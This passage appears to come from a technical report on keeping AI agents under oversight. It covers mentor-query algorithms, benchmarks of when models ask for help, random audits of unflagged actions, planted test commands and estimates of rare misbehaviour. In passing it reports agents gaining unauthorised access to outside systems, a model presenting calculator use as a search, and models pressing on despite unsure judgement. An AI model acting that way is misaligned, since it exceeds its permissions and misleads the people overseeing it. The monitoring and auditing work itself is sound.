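| 10 | 720,000 | 5,997 | 534,000 | 4,447 |

Full supervision would take 8,333 hours, so in ten dimensions the algorithm might save less than half the labour. The number of queries rises with the number of dimensions because the mentor's answers have to cover the whole space of situations. Ten evenly spaced points can cover a line, but covering a ten-dimensional cube about as finely takes ten billion.

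Under the 2024 bound, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls slowly as the agent runs for longer. Between a million and a billion steps, it falls from 10% to about 3% in one dimension and from 72% to 61% in ten dimensions.

The safety guarantee also weakens as dimensions are added. The 2024 bound on regret is proportional to T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T. With every constant set to 1, the bound for a million steps is about 0.14 in one dimension and about 7 in ten dimensions. A bound of 7 guarantees nothing, since regret can never exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 in ten dimensions would take about 10^67 steps.

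These figures don't predict what a company would need. They come from upper bounds that hold in every environment meeting the assumptions, and the missing constants could change them greatly. They are also for an agent that starts with no knowledge, while an agent built on a language model has already learned a lot about which actions are acceptable. Plaut and colleagues suggest in the 2025 paper that starting with a set of recorded decisions could greatly reduce the number of queries, but they leave this for future work and describe the algorithm as "not ready for practical usage".

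In practice, an agent still needs less help when few features of a situation determine what is safe, and when it already has examples close to the situations it will meet. A company could arrange both by giving each agent a narrow job.

### Earning reward as well as avoiding disaster

An agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe may do nothing useful. The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward in an environment where their actions have lasting effects.

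Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell). An agent that can learn only by trying them may get stuck in Hell on its first attempt. Some earlier definitions of regret would count an agent in Hell as successful, because every action there is equally good. The new definition compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so it penalises the agent for ending up in Hell.

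The same algorithm works here unchanged. The agent can incur regret by reaching worse situations than the mentor would have, or by acting worse than the mentor in the situations it reaches. The earlier guarantee limits both, because it holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. An agent that meets this guarantee rarely takes an action whose consequences differ greatly from those of the mentor's action, so it tends to reach similar situations.

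The guarantee for reward is weaker than the one for catastrophe. The average shortfall per step goes to zero, but the total can keep growing. If each step can earn at most 1, the bound for a million steps allows a total shortfall of about 32,000 in one dimension and 534,000 in ten, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

### An agent that assumes the worst

Another line of research uses Bayesian reasoning instead of distances. The agent starts with a list of possible worlds, gives each a probability and updates the probabilities as it gathers evidence. Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed a "pessimistic" agent of this kind in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. It takes the most probable worlds until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, β, perhaps 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those worlds.

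Such an agent avoids anything new, so it might never discover on its own that the mentor has a better method. Cohen and Hutter therefore make it compare its plan with the mentor's. The agent randomly picks one possible world and one guess about how the mentor behaves, each according to its probability. It defers to the mentor if the mentor would do sufficiently better in that world than the agent would in its own worst case. It also defers if every plan it has could lead to zero reward.

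Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help goes to zero. They give no rate for either, so the result doesn't show how many questions the agent would ask in a million steps.

Their safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E, within certain limits on computational complexity, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most

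(1 − β) / (c_E × w)

Here w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true world. The proof uses a twin of that world, identical except that all reward stops forever once E happens. The constant c_E is the twin's initial probability divided by w. Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish the twin from the true world, so if β is high enough, the twin stays among the worlds the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or defers.

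If w and c_E are both 1 in 1,000, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999999. Having the mentor make every decision for a period could raise w and so reduce the pessimism needed.

The designers don't have to list the disasters they want to avoid, or even be able to recognise them. But an agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unknown disaster might also refuse to do harmless new things, such as sending the company's first invoice in a new currency, until the mentor had done them. The protection also covers only the first occurrence of a disaster, so it depends on the mentor never setting a bad precedent.

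Nobody could run this agent as Cohen and Hutter define it. Its set of possible worlds has to include the true one, and a set broad enough to ensure that would be far too large to work through. The agent would also have to compare every possible plan in each world it considered plausible. Cohen and Hutter say the agent is tractable only with very simple sets of worlds, and they offer it as a model for approximations.

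### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gave up the aim of outperforming the mentor. Its agent only imitates a person, called the demonstrator. The agent keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator's behaviour and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. The remaining probability is the chance that the agent asks for help.

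Suppose one model predicts that the demonstrator would approve a refund with 70% probability and refuse it with 30%, while another predicts 40% and 60%. The agent takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it approves the refund 40% of the time, refuses it 30% of the time and asks the demonstrator the remaining 30%. If the models agreed exactly, it would never ask.

A number α sets how improbable a model can be before the agent ignores it. A smaller α makes the agent more cautious. If the true model of the demonstrator starts with probability w, it stays in the set throughout with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. The expected sum of the cubes of the query probabilities, over all time, is at most

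A × (24/w + 12) / α³

where A is the number of possible actions. Because this sum is finite, queries must become less frequent, though they need not stop. For example, a query probability of 1/√t at step t gives cubes that add up to only about 2.6, but it would still lead to about 2,000 queries in the first million steps.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million models of the travel agent to choose from. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever left. About three in eight steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help on about 4% of those steps.

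The theorem's limit is far more conservative than this result. If every model starts with the same probability, the formula gives a limit of about 10^50 for the toy problem, which has no effect over 32,768 steps. The worst-case query counts in Plaut and colleagues' work may also be much higher than an ordinary task requires.

The main safety theorem bounds the probability of any event that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had made every decision. This bound shrinks very slowly as the event becomes rarer. In the restaurant problem, it would be informative only for an event whose probability under the demonstrator had more than 10^19 zeros after the decimal point. The guarantee also assumes that the agent's set of models includes the true one, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. They also have no general method for choosing α.

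If the set contains only programs that run in linear time, the imitator is computable in principle. But there are infinitely many such programs, and tracking the probabilities of enough of them to include a real person's behaviour would be far beyond any computer. The toy problem was manageable because twelve numbers described each model completely.

### Whether a real mentor is reliable

Most of these guarantees make the agent about as safe as its mentor. If the mentor has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, then over a million steps both the mentor and an agent with zero regret have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

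Real mentors may also leave out what the agent needs to know. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) tested agents on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which a human operator knew facts that the agent lacked. In sessions with 19 people, 43% of the replies to a wrong plan omitted the fact that would have corrected it. A language model playing the operator omitted that fact 7% of the time, before Zhou adjusted the model to behave more like the people. Tests with a simulated mentor can therefore make asking for help look more effective than it is.

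Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, so they would also make poor mentors for an agent that asks for help. They might pay more attention to a specific question from an unsure agent than to a routine approval prompt, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Whether agents know when to ask

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. They give the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray, which normally carry similar risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the measure would have to treat the two spots as very different. Coding agents often face such jumps, for example when a repository they push code to turns out to be public.

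Language models usually have no explicit measure of distance and have to detect that something is missing without one. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on 300 database and software tasks. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task so that an agent could not realistically succeed by guessing. A simulated human supplied a missing piece whenever the agent asked about it specifically.

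| | Database tasks solved, full information | Database tasks solved, agent had to ask | Software tasks solved, full information | Software tasks solved, agent had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. Newer models have replaced all four, so current agents may do better.

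The agents had to fill every gap to solve a task, which partly explains the steep drops. Claude Opus 4.6 filled 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If its chance of filling each gap were independent, it would fill all four gaps in a typical task only about 14% of the time. GPT-5.3-Codex filled 14% of the gaps because it seldom asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro filled 59%, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. Some agents failed because they never noticed a gap, while others recognised that they were unsure but carried on anyway.

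An agent can't ask all its questions at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 filled 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it could just read the task. Many questions arose only after it had begun the work, when it may already have taken some actions.

Zhou also found that the models' questions were poorly targeted. Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32% to 41% of similar facts that made no difference. These studies measured failed tasks rather than dangerous actions, but missing information causes both. In the AmPermBench tasks, most of the forbidden actions broke a rule that the agent had never seen.

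An agent that notices its uncertainty must still decide whether it is sure enough to act. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on decisions such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel. They told the models how accurate a simple prediction rule was in each type of case, and measured how accurate it had to be before a model acted, rather than escalated, at least half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. Two other models would have escalated most decisions even if the rule were always right. Switching models could therefore unintentionally change how often a company's agent asks for help.

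When the prompt left out the accuracy figure, the models had to estimate their own accuracy, and they overestimated it in 66% of the cases tested. Training one model to compare the downsides of acting and asking produced almost perfect decisions when the prompt stated the accuracy. Without that figure, the model made the right choice about 84% of the time, because it had learned the calculation but still couldn't reliably estimate its own accuracy.

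High stakes make this much harder. If asking costs $1, a mistake costs $100,000 and the mentor is always right, the agent should act only when it is at least 99.999% sure. In the training, a mistake cost at most 50 times as much as asking, which requires the agent to be 98% sure. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes that a weaker model track its own chance of success and hand the task to a stronger model when that is worthwhile. The method's guarantee also depends on accurate confidence estimates, and it is not yet known whether current models' internal signals are accurate enough.

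### Whether agents follow the rule

The agents in the theorems always ask when the rule requires it, but a language model has only a trained tendency to ask, and it may not ask if questions count against it. Training can strengthen the tendency. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions that filled gaps, which improved both its questions and its success rate. Training on one of the two types of task also helped with the other. A developer could instead put the rule in a trigger, a separate program that stops the agent in unfamiliar situations.

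Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. But it most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

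The theorems are about irreparable harm, so an agent could avoid many questions by asking only before actions it can't undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of about a million actions sampled from its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the example company's agents would ask about 8,000 questions a month. Answering them would take a mentor about 67 hours, compared with 84 hours to review the flags in the earlier example. But a language model made the estimate without seeing what came before or after each action. An agent could also fail to recognise that an action was irreversible, such as deleting files that had no backup.

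## Measuring how much danger passes unflagged

A company can't learn its trigger's miss rate from the flagged actions, because reviewers judge only those actions. Suppose the example company's reviewers judge all 10,089 flags correctly and find 90 dangerous actions. Those 90 are the only dangerous actions the company knows about, and the trigger flagged all of them, so its measured miss rate is zero no matter how many others it missed.

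Reports of damage correct this only slightly. If two of the ten missed actions cause visible trouble, the company knows of 92 dangerous actions and calculates a miss rate of about 2%, when the true rate is 10%.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this error *verification bias*. It occurs when patients with a positive test result are more likely than others to get the definitive examination for the disease. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer.

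The biopsies found 55 cancers, 50 of them in people with abnormal scans, so the scan seems to detect 91% of cancers. But most people with normal scans never had a biopsy. Scaling each group up to its full size gives a different answer:

Cancers with an abnormal scan: 100 × 50/75 ≈ 67

Cancers with a normal scan: 400 × 5/40 = 50

Share the scan detects: 67/(67 + 50) ≈ 57%

The correction works only if the people who had a biopsy resemble the others with the same scan result. Unflagged actions discovered because something broke don't resemble the other unflagged actions, so a company can't use this correction to extrapolate from them.

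The mistake is common even among specialists. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. Some studies use a weaker check for the patients who test negative. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the definitive examination. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a blood clot. A company does the same if it assumes an unflagged action was safe because nobody complained.

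A full check can reveal many problems that earlier tests missed. *Getting It Right* describes a prostate cancer trial that offered all of its nearly 19,000 participants a biopsy at the end, whatever their earlier results. More than half of the men in the placebo group who were found to have cancer had had normal blood tests and physical examinations throughout the seven-year trial.

### Random audits and elusion tests

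The remedy is to audit a random sample of the unflagged actions. Lawyers do this with documents in lawsuits, where one side may have to search hundreds of thousands of files for those relevant to the case. The files it sets aside as irrelevant form the *null set*, and *elusion* is the share of the null set that is actually relevant. The US court opinion in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2021) explains that the parties can estimate elusion by reviewing a random sample of the null set.

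In a patent dispute over neck-worn cooling fans, one company sampled 2,397 documents from a null set of 590,706 and found two relevant ones, according to the decision on FindLaw. That is an elusion rate of only 0.08%, but it implies the null set contained about 490 relevant documents.

Elusion, the share of unflagged actions that are dangerous, differs from the miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions that the trigger fails to flag. At the example company, elusion is about 0.001%, but the miss rate is 10%. To calculate one from the other, the company also needs to know how many dangerous actions the trigger flagged.

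An audit of unflagged actions takes five steps:

1. List every action that ran unflagged during a fixed period, using complete logs. Anthropic once scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search that selected the transcripts had missed some, and a later scan of those revealed another incident.
2. Draw a random sample in which every action has the same chance of selection.
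3. Give the auditors the context they need to judge each action, but hide the trigger's decision. Mixing in some flagged actions stops them from assuming that everything they see has already passed a check.
4. Have a second person check each apparent danger, and count those that are confirmed.
5. Calculate an upper bound on the dangerous share and multiply it by the number of unflagged actions.

The audit can also test the human reviewers. In the cooling-fan case, the null set included documents that a person had read and judged irrelevant, according to the law firm Sidley. For an agent, the audit would likewise include flagged actions that a reviewer approved. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, warns that sampling only the unreviewed documents can make a search look more complete than it was. It recommends also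 sampling the documents that reviewers marked as relevant, which correspond to the agent's rejected actions. If 20 of the company's 90 rejected actions were really harmless, the trigger would have flagged 70 dangerous actions and missed 10, a miss rate of 12.5%.

### The rule of three

Finding no dangerous actions in a sample doesn't prove that there are none in the rest. If a share r of unflagged actions is dangerous, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all harmless is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of r that would make a clean audit only 5% likely:

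(1 − r)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When r is small, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so

r ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. The table applies it to the company's 989,911 unflagged actions and assumes that each review takes 30 seconds. The last column also assumes that the trigger flagged exactly 90 dangerous actions.

| Reviews, all clean | Auditor hours | Upper bound on dangerous share | Missed dangers a month at that bound | Miss rate at that bound |
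|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 25 | 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 92% |
| 30,000 | 250 | 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 52% |
| 300,000 | 2,500 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10% |
| 3,000,000 | 25,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1% |

To support the claim that at most 1 in 100,000 unflagged actions is dangerous, the company needs to review about 300,000 of them and find no dangerous ones. These reviews would take 2,500 hours, or 30% of the time needed for full supervision. This estimate is optimistic because 30 seconds per review leaves little time to read the earlier steps.

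The audit would also probably find at least one dangerous action. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, a sample of 300,000 has only a 5% chance of containing none. If the true rate is 1 in a million, that chance rises to 74%. Each dangerous action found increases the number of reviews required. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one is found and 6.3 after two, so an audit that found two would need about 630,000 reviews to support the same claim.

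The company could spread the work over a year, at 25,000 reviews (208 hours) a month. But if the developer updates the model in June, the reviews from January to May apply to a different agent. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems in use, recommends recording which configuration each piece of evidence applies to, what it depends on and when it expires, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects.

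### Exact intervals for small counts

In a small audit, finding a single dangerous action can greatly change the estimated miss rate. The true rate here is 10%, but if the company reviews 10,000 unflagged actions, there is about a 90% chance that it will find no dangerous ones and estimate a rate of zero. If it finds one, it will estimate that 99 dangerous actions went unflagged, which implies a miss rate of 52%.

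Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published research. One study of a cervical cancer test reported, after correcting for verification bias, that the test detected 100% of cases. A single missed case would have reduced that figure to 70%.

An estimate should therefore come with an interval. If k of n independent cases are misses, the exact 95% binomial interval runs from a lower limit l to an upper limit u. At l, the chance of k or more misses is 2.5%. At u, the chance of k or fewer is 2.5%:

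Sum from i = k to n of C(n, i) × l^i × (1 − l)^(n − i) = 0.025

Sum from i = 0 to k of C(n, i) × u^i × (1 − u)^(n − i) = 0.025

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. In the cooling-fan case, two of 2,397 documents were relevant, which gives an interval of roughly 0.01% to 0.30%, or between 60 and 1,800 documents in the whole null set.

The Claude Code classifier missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions, with an exact confidence interval of 8% to 30%. This interval accounts only for chance, and the way the cases were chosen may matter more. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for the classifier to recognise, its true miss rate is higher than 17%.

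### Auditing suspicious actions more often

An audit finds more dangers for the same labour if it concentrates on the unflagged actions that the trigger scored as most suspicious. The company can correct for the uneven sampling by giving each danger it finds a weight of 1/π, where π was that action's chance of selection:

Estimated number of missed dangers = sum of 1/π over the dangers found

The inverse-probability estimator counts a selected action as two if it had a 1 in 2 chance of selection, because on average the audit will have skipped one like it. The estimate is right on average as long as every unflagged action has some chance of selection.

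Suppose 10,000 of the company's roughly 990,000 unflagged actions scored just below the threshold, including six of the ten dangerous ones. The company audits 5,000 actions from this group and 5,000 from the rest.

| | Unflagged actions | Audited | Weight of each danger found | Actual dangers | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
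| All others | 980,000 | 5,000 | 196 | 4 | 0.02 |

A typical audit finds three dangers in the first group and none in the second, so the estimate is 3 × 2 = 6. A uniform sample of 10,000 would usually have found no dangers. But about one audit in 50 also finds a danger in the second group, which raises the estimate to 202.

Weighted sampling therefore estimates the number of suspicious-looking dangers precisely but the number of harmless-looking ones poorly. The standard deviation of the estimated total is 28, hardly better than the 31 for a uniform sample of the same size. If all ten dangers had been just below the threshold, it would have been about 3. The upper bound for harmless-looking actions is worse than with uniform sampling. With 5,000 clean reviews, it is 588 dangers among the 980,000 actions, while 10,000 clean reviews spread evenly would give an upper bound of 297 for the total.

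A score that doesn't come from the trigger would help more, such as one from Cong and colleagues' automated check of whole workflows. The company could audit the unflagged actions that this check scores as suspicious. It would still need to audit a random sample of the other unflagged actions, because both the trigger and the check may miss some dangers.

### When auditors make mistakes

The calculations so far assume that auditors recognise every danger in the sample. If they recognise only a share s of them, and wrongly report a share g of harmless actions, then the share of actions they report, a, is

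a = rs + (1 − r)g

Solving for r, the true dangerous share, gives

r = (a − g)/(s − g)

When dangers are this rare, even a tiny g ruins the estimate. Auditors who wrongly report 1 harmless action in 10,000 would raise about 30 false alarms in a sample of 300,000 that contains three real dangers. The second check in step 4 is meant to bring g close to zero. The estimate can then be corrected by dividing by s, and the upper bound after a clean audit becomes 3/(ns).

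If auditors catch half of the dangers, the claim of 1 in 100,000 requires 600,000 clean reviews, or 5,000 hours. If they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it requires about 2.2 million, and those would take more than twice as long as full supervision. A company with auditors that inattentive would do better to pay for fewer, more careful reviews.

The value of s may depend on the kind of danger. *Investigating the prostate specific antigen, body mass index and age relationship* reports that biopsies of cadavers detected between 36% and 53% of all prostate cancers, but 80% of clinically significant ones and 85% of large ones. If auditors similarly notice deleted databases more reliably than subtle leaks, applying the same correction to both will overestimate the danger from deletions and underestimate the danger from leaks.

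### Planting dangerous cases

A company can also use planted cases to measure how many dangers its trigger, reviewers and auditors recognise. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them.

For an agent, a planted case can be a dangerous command that appears in the log or on the reviewer's screen but never runs. Sending these cases through the trigger measures m. Putting them directly in front of reviewers measures c, and mixing them into the audit measures s. The company should keep these three tests separate, because a reviewer who sees only the planted cases that the trigger flagged may be getting the easier ones.

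Planting cases provides a lot of data quickly. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 planted commands gives a range of about 9% to 13% for the classifier's miss rate on such commands and about 12% to 16% for the testers' catch rate, if the cases are independent. The example company would wait more than ten months to encounter that many real dangers, while a reviewer can judge 1,000 planted cases in about eight hours.

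The measured miss rate also gives an estimate of the dangers that ran unflagged. If the trigger flagged D dangerous actions and misses a share m, then the number it missed is

D × m/(1 − m)

With 90 flagged dangers and a miss rate of 10%, this calculation gives the correct answer of 10 unflagged dangers. With the classifier's 5.7% miss rate on synthetic data leaks, the answer would be about 5. With its 17% miss rate on real overstepping, the answer would be about 18, and the interval of 8% to 30% around that rate gives a range of 8 to 39. Even between the two central figures, the choice of test cases changes the answer more than threefold.

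Planted cases may be easier than real ones because the people who write them include only dangers they can think of, and often make them obvious. They can also be harder. Anthropic described Apollo Research's synthetic attacks as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Agents and reviewers may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Adapting past incidents makes the cases more realistic but still omits kinds of danger that nobody has noticed. If the trigger misses every danger of some new kind, that kind adds nothing to D, so the formula can't reveal it and only the random audit might find it.

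### Estimating how often a model misbehaves

An audit requires an agent that is already in use, but developers can also estimate how often a model will misbehave before they release it. Most methods for doing this estimate the base rate, p, not the miss rate. However, the dangerous behaviour they uncover could be used to test the trigger on cases produced by the model itself.

The most direct method is to replay real work. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took past conversations, removed the last response and had a new model write its own. Other models then graded the new responses for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.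 If the same limit applied to actions, the example company could measure its overall base rate of 1 in 10,000, but not the rate of any kind of dangerous action that makes up less than 5% of that total.

Some forecasts were much worse. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that a model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search 35.2 times per 100,000, compared with a predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real environment. For coding agents, they had another model imitate the responses of files and services, because an unreleased agent could do real damage on a live system.

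A developer can also extrapolate from common behaviour to rare behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a given bad output. They found that −log(−log p) rises roughly linearly with log n, where p is the highest such probability expected in a sample of n prompts.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 (10^−4) chance of producing the bad output, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 100 (10^−2) chance. The exponent has halved, from −4 to −2. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a 1 in 10 chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 about a 1 in 3 chance. A model could therefore pass a test of 1,000 prompts and still fail about a third of the time on one of the next 100,000.

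Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Each forecast extends a line fitted to only the ten riskiest test prompts, so the choice of test prompts can shift it considerably. They also assumed that future prompts would resemble the test prompts, which may not hold once people start giving an agent new kinds of work.

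*Importance sampling* makes the rare behaviour common and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. They sampled k answers from the altered model and gave each harmful one a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one:

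Estimated probability = (1/k) × sum of the weights of the harmful answers

If 250 of 500 answers are harmful, and each was 5,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original, the same correction as in the weighted audit gives an estimate of 250 × (1/5,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of about this size from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many. They also showed why testing each prompt once is not enough. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts.

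Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, extended the approach to events as rare as one in a billion by retraining the altered model to produce them. In one set of tests, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. After training, estimates from 128 samples each were accurate to within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repetitions, averaged over events. But the two models were small by current standards, and the events in this set depended on whether particular words or word fragments appeared in the output, which is much simpler than an agent leaking data.

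The altered model also has to misbehave in all the ways the original would. If it hardly ever produces one of the original's common failures, the estimate will usually be too low, but far too high in the rare case where a sample contains that failure. A weighted audit has the same problem with dangerous actions that look harmless.

Importance sampling requires the model's output probabilities, which a company that rents an agent may not have. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's responses. It estimates the probability of a severe behaviour in stages. The first stage might find the worst 10% of responses, and the next would search among similar prompts for the worst 10% of those. If three such stages produce a group in which 20% of responses are severe enough, the estimated probability is 0.1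 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote excessively long answers. Length suits the method because it varies by degree, which gives the search intermediate stages to follow. Deleting a database has no such stages, unless someone can define a reliable measure of how close an agent came to doing it. The prompts also came from an artificial distribution, and the researchers caution that their figures don't show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

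No available method has reliably estimated the rate of one-in-a-million failures by a leading model doing long tasks with real tools. Such estimates are also hard to check, because ordinary sampling can't practically measure the true probability of events this rare. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) develops scoring rules to evaluate estimates of probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

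### From a rate to expected harm

Ten missed dangers a month could mean ten overwritten drafts or ten leaks of customer data, so the company has to sort dangers by severity to calculate residual risk. Anthropic graded actions from 0 to 10. A 0 is a reversible change, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is about as severe as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all of its source code.

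Srivastava writes the expected loss as the probability of a failure, multiplied by the probability that the failure causes harm, multiplied by the average severity of that harm. The middle factor allows for backups and other protections that may still prevent damage after the action has run. Applying the formula to three classes of missed action might give these results for the example company:

| Severity | Missed actions a month | Chance of harm | Loss if harm occurs | Expected monthly loss |
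|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 8 | 50% | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Serious | 1.9 | 50% | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| Extreme | 0.1 | 30% | $30 million | $900,000 |

The total is about $1 million a month, or $100,000 per missed action, which matches the average loss assumed earlier. Ninety per cent of the total comes from a kind of action that occurs once every ten months. The company would lose $30 million about once every 33 months and relatively small amounts the rest of the time, so the average doesn't describe a typical month.

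Srivastava advises against turning harms that have no price, such as injuries or lost trust, into numbers and averaging them with financial losses. The company can instead report the probability of reaching each level of harm, such as a 3% chance of extreme harm each month.

A random audit gives only a very loose limit on how many extreme actions go unflagged. If the company reviewed 300,000 unflagged actions and found no extreme ones, it still couldn't rule out ten a month, with an expected loss of $90 million. It would learn more by auditing every action capable of extreme harm. If those are all among the agents' 8,000 or so irreversible actions a month, a reviewer could audit all 8,000 in 67 hours, or use the same time to check them before they run.

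## Flagging thresholds with statistical guarantees

An audit estimates how many dangerous actions a trigger has already missed. A company can also use labelled actions to set the trigger's threshold in advance, so that it can be, for example, 95% confident that the share of unreviewed actions that are dangerous is below a chosen limit. This works with any trigger that gives each action a risk score, but if the score is poor, the company has to review more actions to meet the limit.

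### Choosing a threshold

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the limit, α, and the acceptable chance of being wrong, δ (5% for 95% confidence).
2. Draw a random sample of recent actions that played no part in building the trigger, and have reviewers label each one as dangerous or harmless. These are the calibration actions.
3. List K candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
4. For each candidate, count the calibration actions it would leave unreviewed and the dangerous ones among them. Then calculate an upper confidence bound on the dangerous share.
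5. Correct the bounds for the number of candidates. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, calculates each bound with an error chance of δ/K instead of δ.
6. Among the candidates whose bound is below α, use the one that flags the fewest actions. If none passes, review everything.

Without the correction, a bad threshold could pass by luck. If 20 thresholds all exceeded the limit, and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed.

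Suppose the example company labels 200,000 actions, which takes 1,667 hours, and finds 20 dangerous ones. It wants at most 1 in 20,000 unreviewed actions to be dangerous, and it tests five thresholds.

| Share of actions flagged | Calibration actions left unreviewed | Dangerous ones among them | Upper bound on dangerous share | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180,000 | 0 | 1 in 39,000 | Yes |
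| 3% | 194,000 | 1 | 1 in 29,000 | Yes |
| 1% | 198,000 | 2 | 1 in 24,000 | Yes |
| 0.3% | 199,400 | 5 | 1 in 15,000 | No |
| 0.1% | 199,800 | 9 | 1 in 11,000 | No |

The company would flag 1% of actions. The limit would allow the company to miss about 50 dangerous actions a month, although the sample suggests the true number is closer to 10.

### What each method promises

The escalation formula requires a penalty for every error. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out that such penalties are often hard to set, for example when an autopilot hands control back to a driver, so they set a limit on the error rate instead. For an image classifier that can decline to answer, their method repeatedly halves the range of possible thresholds to find one that meets the limit. With 5,000 labelled images this takes 13 steps, so the bound on the error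 rate at each step uses δ/13, where δ is the allowed probability that the true error rate exceeds the limit.

They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes, where their classifier was wrong 6.5% of the time. With the error rate limited to 1% at 99.9% confidence, the classifier answered for 79% of new images and was wrong on 0.92% of those.
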